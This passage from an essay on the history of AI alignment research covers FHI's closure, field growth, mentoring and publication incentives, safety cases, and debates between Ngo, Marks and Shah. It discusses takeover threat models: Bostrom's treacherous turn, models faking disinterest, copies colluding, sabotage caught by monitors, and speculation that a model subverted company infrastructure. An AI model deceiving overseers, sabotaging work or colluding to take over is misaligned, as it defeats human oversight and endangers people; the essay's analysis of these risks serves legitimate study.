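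Ough's account is independent, but it relies mostly on people from FHI. The Faculty chair declined to comment, so there is no detailed public account of the Faculty's side.

Some people blamed the closure on an email that Bostrom sent in 1996, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published it with an apology in January 2023, when a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, barred him from contacting his colleagues, and concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

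The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't explain it. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* reported being consulted in an earlier review of FHI's place at Oxford, and described relations with the university at that time as already "highly dysfunctional". The email could still have affected the decision in late 2023. For seven months staff couldn't speak to their director, and the university wouldn't discuss FHI's future with anyone else. Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the closure, and says the university told him it had not.

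FHI also had an embarrassing association with the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried. His planned giving had excited many people at FHI, but in late 2022 he turned out to have committed a huge fraud. Cherwell, the student newspaper, put the most hostile accusation against FHI in the headline of its report on the closure, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. These episodes probably cost FHI sympathy at Oxford, but they too came after the freeze.

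One contributor to the LessWrong discussion had heard that the trouble came largely from hiring many junior people quickly for the AI governance team and the young researchers' programme. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the explanation. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone sympathetic to Oxford thought that some of FHI's research had turned into activism, and cited a proposal for a national biosecurity institute as an example. Others answered that academics recommend policies all the time.

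None of these explanations is about alignment. FHI's work did have critics, including Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, who thought a good part of it was low quality. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. But Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

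The Faculty didn't object to FHI's subject. It also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar long-term questions in a more conventional academic style and outlasted FHI, although it has since closed too. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same Faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff. Oxford therefore seems to have closed FHI because of how the institute worked and how it treated its hosts. The closure provides almost no evidence about whether researchers should understand an AI before they run it.

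### Bostrom's control problem

FHI's most important contribution to the demanding criteria was the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of ensuring that a superintelligent system does what its makers want. Two ideas that FHI researchers had developed explain why this might be difficult. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so a more intelligent system won't necessarily be kinder. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals will have reasons to seek many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

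Bostrom concluded that developers must solve the control problem in advance and apply the solution successfully to the first superintelligent system. They couldn't count on noticing and repairing a fault, because a system with bad aims might cooperate until it was strong enough to turn on its makers, a scenario Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

Bostrom divided the possible solutions into limits on what a system can do, such as isolating it from the outside world, and ways of giving it the right motives. He thought the limits could only be temporary, so developers would eventually have to get the motives right. A safety case can rest largely on such limits, but by his argument they don't solve the problem.

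The book begins with an unfinished fable by Bostrom about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, says they should learn how to tame owls first, but most of the flock goes off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Experimental researchers make much the same objection to theory-first alignment.

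FHI researchers explored many partial solutions to the alignment problem. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied how to isolate an AI that only answers questions. Others worked on systems that people could safely interrupt, on learning human values from behaviour, and on having a person block dangerous actions while a system is still learning. Nobody solved the problem, though Ough reports that one researcher was overjoyed when he briefly thought he had.

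Some at FHI doubted that the problem had to take the form Bostrom described. In 2019, a year before the freeze, Eric Drexler, a senior FHI researcher and engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people would seldom need a single superintelligent agent with its own goals. They could get most of the benefits from many specialized AI services, which he thought were also closer to what companies would want to build. If Drexler was right, developers could avoid some of the danger through how they designed and combined systems, without needing a complete theory of a superintelligent agent's motives.

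The book's success made the demanding criteria more respectable. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. It also helped change Karnofsky's mind. FHI therefore mainly contributed an argument for wanting a solution in advance and brought that argument to a wide audience.

### Where the staff went

Many of the people who had worked on AI at FHI left well before it closed.

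| Person or group | Work at FHI | When they left | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Technical AI safety | Before the freeze | Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk |
| Jan Leike | Technical AI safety | Before the freeze | Head of alignment at OpenAI, later at Anthropic |
| Governance of AI team | Rules and institutions for AI | 2021 | The independent Centre for the Governance of AI |
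| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | During the freeze | Co-founder of a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk and ethics | At the closure | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, then Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI |
| Eric Drexler | AI strategy and future technology | At the closure | AI governance and strategy |
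| Anders Sandberg | Long-term futures | At the closure | The Mimir Center, a research centre in Stockholm |
| Nick Bostrom | Director | At the closure | The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which studies how present actions affect humanity's long-term future |

Ough estimates that dozens of other former staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Sandberg writes that the governance team left Oxford to escape the Faculty's restrictions, and it has since become one of the leading organizations in its field.

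FHI was doing little technical alignment research when Oxford closed it in 2024. Dewey and Leike had left while it was still growing, and the senior researchers who stayed to the end worked mostly on other questions.

The freeze probably did more harm to alignment than the closure. It stopped FHI from taking on new research scholars, who could spend two years there learning from the staff and choosing their own questions. The institute had also paid for doctoral students from nearly every part of the university. After the early years, staff felt little pressure to publish in the usual journals. These conditions suited someone who wanted to work on a theory of alignment that might take years to produce a paper, although most of the scholars worked on other things.

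### Whether the criteria moved with the topics

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) claimed on its closing page that topics once confined to "the margins of a single philosophy department" had spread to AI companies, governments, nonprofits and academic centres. The topics did spread, but people can take up a topic without adopting the standard its first researchers applied. Sandberg more carefully notes that many of FHI's successors "are not FHI-like or have different goals".

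The careers of former staff suggest that they often didn't keep the demanding criteria after leaving. Dewey became a funder sceptical of MIRI's theory, and Leike worked at companies that mostly apply working criteria. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies how society should manage AI, which is useful under either standard but doesn't settle what counts as a solution. Armstrong's start-up perhaps has the aim closest to FHI's original one.

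This shift began too early for the closure to have caused it. Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, when FHI was expanding. In the AI safety section of FHI's closing list, the last paper directly about an agent that might resist human control dates from 2016. The later papers cover expert forecasts, models of human decision-making, Drexler's AI services and truthful AI. The list is selective and leaves out Armstrong's work on utility indifference and corrigibility, but it suggests that FHI itself had turned to other topics before it lost any support.

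FHI's efforts to win over AI researchers may have contributed to this. Sandberg recalls that many of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's staff responded by regularly attending and publishing at AI conferences. This helped make the field credible. It also gave mainstream AI reviewers a say in which results were good enough to publish, and they would have found it hard to judge a theory of systems that didn't yet exist.

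FHI tended to hand its topics on to others, who could then decide what counted as progress, so it might have lost its influence over the criteria for alignment even if it had thrived. Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking since *Superintelligence*, but he no longer had an institute where he could hire people to work on the control problem. If losing FHI weakened the demanding criteria, it probably did so through young researchers who took other jobs after 2020, and nobody has tracked what they would otherwise have worked on.

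## How laboratories, mentors and publication set the working criteria

Young researchers who wanted to work on alignment after 2020 had more options than before, even though FHI could no longer hire and MIRI was scaling back. AI companies were enlarging their safety teams, new nonprofits were testing models, and training programmes were matching newcomers with mentors. These organizations weakened the demanding criteria without having to refute them, because they needed people for other work, and the people they took on learned to judge results by the standards of that work.

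### Employers

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Adding up its list of active organizations by main research area gives these totals:

| Main area of the organization | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental research | 190 |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks | 122 |
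| Evaluations of what models can and will do | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Control, or getting useful work from a model that may attempt sabotage | 11 |
| Alignment of several interacting AIs | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Everything else | 30 |

The eight people in agent foundations worked at three small organizations. According to the list, MIRI had ten researchers before 2024. If all ten had stayed, agent foundations would still have made up less than 3 per cent of the field. MIRI's withdrawal therefore explains little of the imbalance, which came mostly from growth in the rest of the field.

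These figures are rough guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Everyone at an organization is assigned to the same area, so a theorist at Google DeepMind isn't counted as a theorist. Readers also thought the numbers for the AI companies were too low. The list includes 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, or 15 per cent of the total. Even if the true number is twice that, most safety researchers worked elsewhere, so the companies couldn't have set the field's standards just by employing most of its researchers.

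*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorted researchers by agenda instead of employer. Each entry took about two hours. The review listed between one and ten people working on the tiling problem and three on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering neural networks.

Estimates of how many people work on alignment depend on what the person counting considers success. *PSA*, a post from 2026, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions it lists are Christiano's Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new group called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. It treats evaluations, control and policy as indirect work. A critic called this a significant overstatement and asked why Christiano's speculative research should count when efforts to make current models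 more honest did not. The critic said those efforts also teach people how to supervise more capable systems, although companies often don't publish what they learn.

### From prosaic to pragmatic alignment

Christiano did more than anyone to make alignment something people could study with ordinary machine learning. He asked researchers to consider prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". As Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* (2026), Christiano was arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included people at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

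Christiano's proposal changed which systems researchers should plan for, but it didn't lower the standard for success. Someone could expect AGI to come from neural networks and still want to explain in advance why a particular network was safe. Christiano's own method, iterated amplification, began with such an argument, which held that if an AI that imitates a person is safe, a large team of such AIs might be much more capable than a person and still be safe. Yudkowsky replied that this only moved the hard part of the problem into the interactions between the AIs.

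Ngo thinks the name "prosaic AI alignment" caused some of the later confusion. Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers could easily take it to mean a prosaic approach to aligning AI. Ngo now hopes to use a deeper understanding of intelligence to align neural networks that other people have built without that understanding, an approach that Christiano's way of dividing the subject also left out.

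By about 2018 there were three similar proposals for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that can do things they can't easily check. Besides iterated amplification, there was Geoffrey Irving's proposal that AIs should debate each other in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike's that AIs should help people evaluate other AIs. But the practical work that followed was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers started with simple behaviour in toy environments and moved on to language models. In one OpenAI experiment, people preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of a model more than 100 times its size. (The comparison may flatter the method, because the smaller model had been trained to please the same kind of judges.)

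That result was a great commercial success, and it gave teams a new way to check whether a method worked, by asking people which answers they liked better. The original proposals were meant to keep working when people could no longer judge the answers, which this test did not measure. DeepMind and Anthropic trained assistants in much the same way. In its first paper, Anthropic wrote that most alignment research was too specialized or too speculative, and that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Earlier researchers had such an excuse because they had no capable general-purpose AI to study.

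Ngo calls the outcome pragmatic alignment, meaning a whole group of people who justified their work by its expected effect on how AGI would turn out, and who almost never publicly objected when others misused such arguments. His main example is the overhang argument, which holds that if progress is slow now, easy improvements will pile up and someone will later make them all at once, so it is safer to make them early. Christiano used this argument to defend work on language-model agents, and Sam Altman used it to defend faster progress in algorithms. Altman then planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have added to the surplus of computing power he had warned about. Ngo observes that safety-minded people found reasons to speed up nearly every ingredient of AI progress. In his view, this left "alignment research" with almost no definite meaning.

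Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and criticizes his own conduct there, so he is well placed to describe how people talked. His account of their motives is less reliable. He withdrew one accusation, that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to delay an important paper for safety reasons, after readers pointed him to new evidence. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, a project others defended on safety grounds, and has also disputed that human feedback was crucial to ChatGPT. The order of the companies' actions is much better documented than anyone's reasons for them. That order is consistent with the standard having changed because employers' projects came with their own measures of success, whether or not anyone was insincere.

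### Mentors and selection

Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, a twelve-week fellowship with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. It trained 446 people in its first four years, and about 80 per cent of its former fellows work in AI safety or security. For summer 2026 it received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers.

Applicants could choose several tracks. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 36 had chosen theory. Theory still drew 687 applicants. Mentors ranked 75 of them as worth taking, and just under half of those 75 received offers, compared with 73 per cent of ranked applicants on the empirical track. A shortage of places with theoretical mentors might explain the difference, though the overlap between tracks makes it hard to be sure.

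MATS scored candidates for the empirical track with a formula:

*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

Machine learning engineering made up half of the mark for technical execution, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. Mathematics counted for 7 per cent of the total mark and the two kinds of engineering for 28 per cent. The mark for research skills also depended on how closely a candidate's experience matched the projects they had applied for. Candidates with directly relevant experience kept the full mark, while those with distant experience kept 60 per cent of it. If two candidates would otherwise score 80 out of 100 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience would get 80, and the one who had spent three years on decision theory might get 64.

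This is a sensible way to choose people for experimental projects, and it involves no judgement about success criteria. But it favours people who already do the same kind of work as the mentors, and some of those people will become mentors themselves.

MATS still offers projects in agent foundations, so newcomers who get a place can learn theory there, but what they learn to count as a good result depends on their mentor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, teaches a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers identify what stands between the present situation and a good one when AGI arrives, then concentrate on the parts where research can help. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* contrasts this approach with complete reverse-engineering of a network, which might have let someone explain why a trained network was safe. Pragmatic interpretability aims at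 simpler tools, such as a detector for hidden goals, which researchers can test on substitute tasks. The criteria have thus become more modest even in interpretability, a field that MIRI never led.

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks that researchers who try to work on the central problem see no way to begin, and turn within seconds to something easier. One reader thought hiring was a likelier cause, because companies do a lot of engineering and so hire excellent engineers, who are good at making immediate progress on well-defined problems but have less practice at choosing a direction. Another researcher blamed short grants and training programmes, which expect newcomers to start experiments within days. This researcher said that many junior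 people took up AI control without learning why its originators had chosen it.

An organizer of ILIAD, a theoretical conference that Wentworth had singled out for praise, shared some of these worries but thought it silly to dismiss mainstream work wholesale. The organizer considered research on debate vitally important and thought that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour probably influenced policy more than deep science did.

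### Publication

The three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a language model's classification of their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent of all accepted papers. Of the safety papers, 657 were on interpretability, 457 on methods of training aligned models, and 27 on agent foundations.

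The low numbers don't prove that reviewers disliked theory, because the same count included only nine papers on AI control, a field that several companies and funders strongly support. Safety researchers publish much of their work on forums or as reports, and agent foundations researchers have always done so. Still, a conference paper helps someone get a university post or a company job, and experimental researchers can publish one without changing how they work.

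Experimental results are also easier for outsiders to evaluate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* observes that empirical alignment research "looks like normal science", and warns that some other kinds may be especially difficult to judge. A reviewer who has never thought about superintelligence can check whether a detector beats the previous one. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, presented this as a reason for hope, since alignment was a machine learning problem on which people could do "real science" as models advanced, but it also said that existing techniques would predictably fail on superhuman systems.

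A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy team, who started in 2018, recalled that the team guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that alarmism wasn't useful, that people were confusing AI with films like *Terminator*, and that DeepMind's systems would be safe by design. Months of internal lobbying changed this, and the safety team could then publish more, as long as the tone was positive. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't expect AGI soon, not from the top of the company. Under these conditions, a researcher would have found it easier to publish an improvement to a model than an argument that nobody knew how to make more capable models safe.

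Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, says he publishes less than he used to. Much of the work applies a known technique to Anthropic's own training system and would interest few people. Some of it would reveal proprietary information, and some makes models more valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors.

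### Credit for restraint

MIRI kept its research private partly to avoid helping people build dangerous AI. Jan Kulveit, who left FHI to lead the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described what his group gave up by making a similar decision. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models were held back by having no equivalent of pen and paper to think with. They also discussed why models would be weak at acting on their own and how software could help. These ideas looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went on studying agents made up of other agents.

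Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. The group became better funded in 2026 and is now growing fairly quickly, but Kulveit doesn't think this changes the basic problem.

Rewarding restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. One reader suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of the idea and revealing the text once other people had caught up. Another had considered this but found that proving they had a good version of the idea would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, for something they didn't intend to use. A third suggested blaming people for harmful work instead of rewarding restraint, much as governments tax pollution.

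Kulveit also pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about the company. A more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Ngo accepted that his money and prestige came from working at OpenAI, and said readers should be more sceptical of his advice for that reason.

Others disagreed about how much company experience helps a person's reputation. One commenter complained that early company staff get far more respect than MIRI's researchers, and that nobody invites Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, onto podcasts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the people around him respect Garrabrant highly and hold working at an AI company seriously against someone. Both could be right, because theorists can keep the respect of a small community while most of the jobs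 go to people it distrusts.

Rewards may also affect what people believe. Kulveit argued that few people knowingly do harmful work for money. More often, he said, their beliefs shift until the work they are rewarded for seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligence only makes their justifications better. Another researcher objected that he could probably earn ten times as much working on AI capabilities, and that he refused because he didn't want to die. Kulveit said he knew tens of people who could resist in this way without harming themselves, but he didn't think most people could keep it up. If he is right, many researchers could come to accept more modest criteria without hearing an argument against the demanding ones.

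### Evidence from the life sciences

Nobody has measured this process in alignment, but economists have studied something similar in medicine and biology. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. A premature death removes a field's leader for reasons unrelated to whether the leader's ideas are right. The economists identified each scientist's narrow subfields by finding articles on closely related topics, then compared publication in those subfields, before and after the death, with publication in similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

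After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more on average. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader. Fewer of them entered subfields where the dead scientist's close associates still had influence over funding or journals.

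A change in who leads a field can alter what its members publish even if nobody has refuted anything. But the effects are much too small to explain what happened in alignment, where agent foundations fell to about 1 per cent of the field mainly because other work grew so fast. MIRI's leaders also gave up their programme partly because of how the research had gone, a complication that studying deaths avoids. FHI's hiring freeze is a better parallel, though FHI was doing little technical alignment research by then.

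The study also gives no reason to assume that a field gets worse when it loses its leaders. The outsiders' papers did well, at least as measured by later citations. If theorists had too much influence over alignment in its early years, losing them may have let in useful work they would have discouraged.

### The criteria in use

In 2023 Karnofsky described how people might avoid an AI takeover without much growth in the alignment field or any surprising discovery. He called this "success without dignity", in answer to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", and put its chance at more than 10 per cent. In his scenario, companies first build AI systems of roughly human ability that happen to be safe, with the help of imperfect measures. These measures might include training some AIs to look for signs of danger in others, or searching hard for situations in which a model misbehaves. Large numbers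 of these systems then help people align more capable ones and restrain dangerous ones.

Karnofsky expected the measures to be fallible and the safety standards to be open to abuse. He compared them to a bed net with large holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria. Since the outcome could go either way, he thought "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds". He counted it as success if no takeover happened, even if nobody knew beforehand that it wouldn't.

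A safety case requires more, because someone has to make the argument before a system goes into use. It has four parts. For the power company's grid agent, the claim is that the agent is unlikely to cause a serious blackout. The evidence is the 400 clean test jobs and the 95 per cent of planted changes that reviewers caught. The argument connects the two, and includes the assumption that the tests resemble real work. The threshold is the level of risk the company will accept. At the rates the company calculated, an agent that does 5,000 jobs a year could leave sabotage in place almost twice a year. That may be tolerable if the worst result is a blackout of several hours, but somebody has to choose the threshold, because the evidence doesn't determine it.

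In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out four kinds of argument a developer could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first two are that the system is unable to cause one and that outside controls would prevent it. Failing those, the developer could argue that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could, or could rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. The third kind comes closest to the demanding criteria and is by far the hardest to support with tests.

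AI companies express their thresholds in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a highly capable model. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind said in the same year that its safety cases should show how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels". In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The companies publish many of the underlying test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A company can meet any of these standards without explaining why training gave a model the aims it has, and its own staff usually decide whether the evidence is enough.

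### Can each model vouch for the next?

Marks wrote to Ngo in 2026 that he was probably a central example of someone Ngo would want to change careers, and set out what his own plan required. For simplicity, he imagined that companies develop AI in separate generations. For each generation N:

1. AI-N does not take over.
2. AI-N is useful enough in ensuring that both conditions hold for the next generation. It must not sabotage this work, and it must be good enough at it.

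The plan resembles mathematical induction, in which one proves a statement for the number 1 and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. MIRI's tiling agents needed a proof before they approved a successor, while Marks would rely on evidence from earlier models and on their help.

Evidence that a generation meets the conditions still leaves some risk that it does not. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of meeting them, independently of the others, the chance that 20 in a row all do so is about 82 per cent. Keeping the total risk over those 20 generations to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of at most about 1 in 2,000 per generation.

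Ngo objected that nobody could measure such a rate. Developers have no "solid feedback signal on how close you are to takeover", so they can keep believing the plan is working until it fails. He thought all the AGI companies were roughly in this position. He compared them to the British governors of India, who ruled a far larger population only because it was divided. Their position could have collapsed quickly once Indians felt solidarity. Copies of one model might cooperate much more easily than people do. Ngo guessed that Anthropic had no compelling reason to rule out that its model Claude had already subverted part of the company's computing infrastructure.

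He suggested instead the condition that an AI should not gain more power for itself than people gain by using it. That might give some warning of a takeover, because power can grow gradually beforehand. But he admitted that it is hard to say what counts as having control, and he didn't propose a way to measure it.

Marks had already agreed that the reasons an AI doesn't take over will change. At present it isn't able to, but later the reasons might include better defences against cyberattacks, stronger safeguards on the model, or a lack of interest in taking over. Developers can test some of these separately, which partly answers Ngo. For instance, they can measure how often a monitor catches planted sabotage, without waiting for a real attempt. Lack of interest is much harder to test because a model could fake it, and the demanding criteria were designed for this case.

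Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, openly accepted this limit in another exchange with Ngo. He argued that control, monitoring of a model's written reasoning and similar methods could prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and so could solve misalignment, though people wouldn't necessarily be able to know this in advance. Ngo's earlier *Defining alignment research* had distinguished engineering, which mainly tries to make things work, from science, which mainly tries to understand how they work. He replied to Shah that one sign of a scientific approach is that people would know beforehand if it had succeeded. He had not always cared about this, but now did. Shah thought that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering in this broad sense, which includes much academic research.

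Marks defended company research as better science. He argued that alignment and capabilities are hard to separate, so researchers who avoid questions about capabilities, or keep the answers secret, will learn less. He also defended Christiano's decision to study human feedback before debate. If debate seems to work, researchers can tell how much of the benefit comes from the debating, and how much from having people judge the answers, only if they have studied the simpler method first. He also thought practical applications help separate real insights from illusions. Marks noted that many interpretability researchers think their own field is full of poor work, and he suspected that Ngo was too confident of recognizing progress by argument alone.

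Ngo answered that researchers learn very little from asking whether a method works, compared with trying to explain something surprising. He praised several experimental projects that had tried to explain surprising things, including Owain Evans's work, so he wasn't defending theory against experiment. He also said he had started far from agent foundations and kept moving towards it, and that he now understood why a field can take decades to recognize a breakthrough.

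If Marks is right, AI companies owe part of their influence to having what theorists lacked, which is systems on which researchers can test their ideas and find them wrong. The change in criteria would then be partly a result of better evidence, as well as of money and jobs. But this advantage is greatest for questions that researchers can test on current models. Companies also have a commercial reason to pursue many of those questions, because a model that ignores instructions or invents facts is harder to sell. They have less commercial reason to study whether a model behaves well only until it can safely stop, because such a model would still sell in the meantime.

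## Whether the demanding criteria lost the argument

Marks's defence of experimental work leads to a stronger claim, that the demanding criteria lost on their merits. On this view, AI developed in ways that MIRI and Bostrom hadn't expected, and funders and recruits noticed. The organizations would then have declined because they lost the argument, not the other way around.

### The case against the criteria

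MIRI wanted people to understand general intelligence before they built it, and deep learning made that look unnecessary. Ngo works on agent foundations, but he accepts in *What just happened?* that Christiano was right about prosaic AGI. Companies have come much closer to AGI, and Ngo writes that "we haven't learned any fundamentally new things about intelligence in the process". Developers who can build AI without a theory won't wait for one, and a theory that arrives after the AI is built can't guide its design.

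The case for the demanding criteria also depends on how suddenly AI improves, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If AI improves gradually, people will see the danger coming. They can test systems slightly weaker than themselves and involve governments, so they don't have to get every detail right in advance. If AI improves suddenly, they will need a theory of alignment beforehand, developed without any chance to learn by trial and error.

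Christiano expected gradual change, which he defined as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. (It now doubles about every 25 years.) Yudkowsky expected sudden change. Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano's case for a much slower transition than Yudkowsky first predicted, and researchers have had years of weaker models to study. But output hasn't yet doubled in four years or in one, so Christiano's test remains unresolved.

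Language models also turned out to understand what people want better than many had feared. Soares and Fallenstein had worried that an AI trained on scenes of happy people might manufacture cheerful puppets. A modern language model can explain why puppets aren't what people want, so its trainers can start from a concept the model already has. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) says its author's estimate of the risk has fallen over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models.

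Agent foundations produced little that applies to these models. An early contributor to Löbian cooperation, in which programs cooperate by proving things about each other, conceded in 2026 that the field didn't seem to have much connection to the AIs people are now developing. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to judge whether it deserved money.

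Another researcher has written that it is hard to imagine a relevant experiment because powerful agents don't exist yet. A critic replied that people and current AI models both behave somewhat like agents, and that experiments on the models are cheap. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which would probably be just as messy. The critic also thought that theorists draw too much comfort from abstract mathematics that later proved useful, since people rarely mention the much larger amount that didn't.

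Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought MIRI's strategy was a serious misjudgement. For years MIRI had planned for a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, to build a self-improving AI that would act in humanity's interest. Dai thought a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for the attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's statements from about 2013, which he had not seen it clearly retract, and a former employee who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

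Dai's criticism weakens any argument that MIRI deserved deference because it saw the danger early. It does less harm to the criteria, because requiring confidence to be justified should catch mistakes like a small group's confidence that it could build a safe superintelligence.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* perhaps makes a better argument against the criteria by comparing alignment with other engineering. It estimates, with help from language models, that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into alignment. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than three million. The essay places alignment somewhere between the two, with 10 to 20 per cent of the work done. It argues that success probably doesn't depend on one abstract breakthrough, because engineers in most fields make things safe by adding precautions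 and fixing faults until the risk is low enough.

The figures are very rough, and the steam engine is a mixed example. Engineers needed thermodynamics, a new branch of physics, to make boilers safe. The essay estimates that thermodynamics took only 3 or 4 per cent of the effort, so a theory can be essential even when few people work on it. The essay allows that alignment may need a similar new body of knowledge, and says the field is unlikely to finish in time at its present rate.

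### What the evidence counts against

Much of this evidence concerns agent foundations, which was one attempt to meet the criteria, and even agent foundations had several different justifications. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that supporters and critics were often discussing different ones. They separated four:

| Argument | What the research has to deliver | An objection |
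|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, such as how a faulty decision procedure might fail | The same knowledge may help people build dangerous AI sooner |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, even without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts, and vague ones may not help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a safe AI from scratch | No such theory may exist, or real systems may be unable to use it |
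| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | The same objections apply, and the task is harder |

Dai made the first argument, but the objection beside it is part of why he stopped working on decision theory. The other three arguments are for a stronger claim, that alignment is impossible without the theory.

Precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand the advanced AI that designers choose to build, and predict its behaviour, well enough to be satisfied. Prediction needs a theory that lets people do this for every advanced AI, including systems that nobody designed to be understood.

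Deep learning weakens the case for precise specification the most. A recipe for one safe AI is of little use if companies finish a different kind first. A predictive theory would still be valuable, since it would cover trained networks too, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had promised one. Wentworth had promised such a theory, and compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things they could never work out in practice from quantum mechanics. Ngo now wants something in between, a theory good enough for neural networks that need not cover every possible mind.

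Researchers still disagree about whether such a theory can exist. Shah expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise for anyone to build several further layers of reasoning on them, as economists try to do when they reason from individual preferences to prices and then to inflation. Christiano suspects that good reasoning is simply messy. When a reader raised a similar doubt in 2026, Ngo answered that physics must have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and that people can't easily distinguish a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. Years earlier he had argued almost the reverse, that planetary motion is unusually easy to formalize and that someone who wrote elegant equations about what makes people happy or start-ups succeed might waste a great deal of time. Neither comparison establishes whether intelligence can be formalized as planetary motion was.

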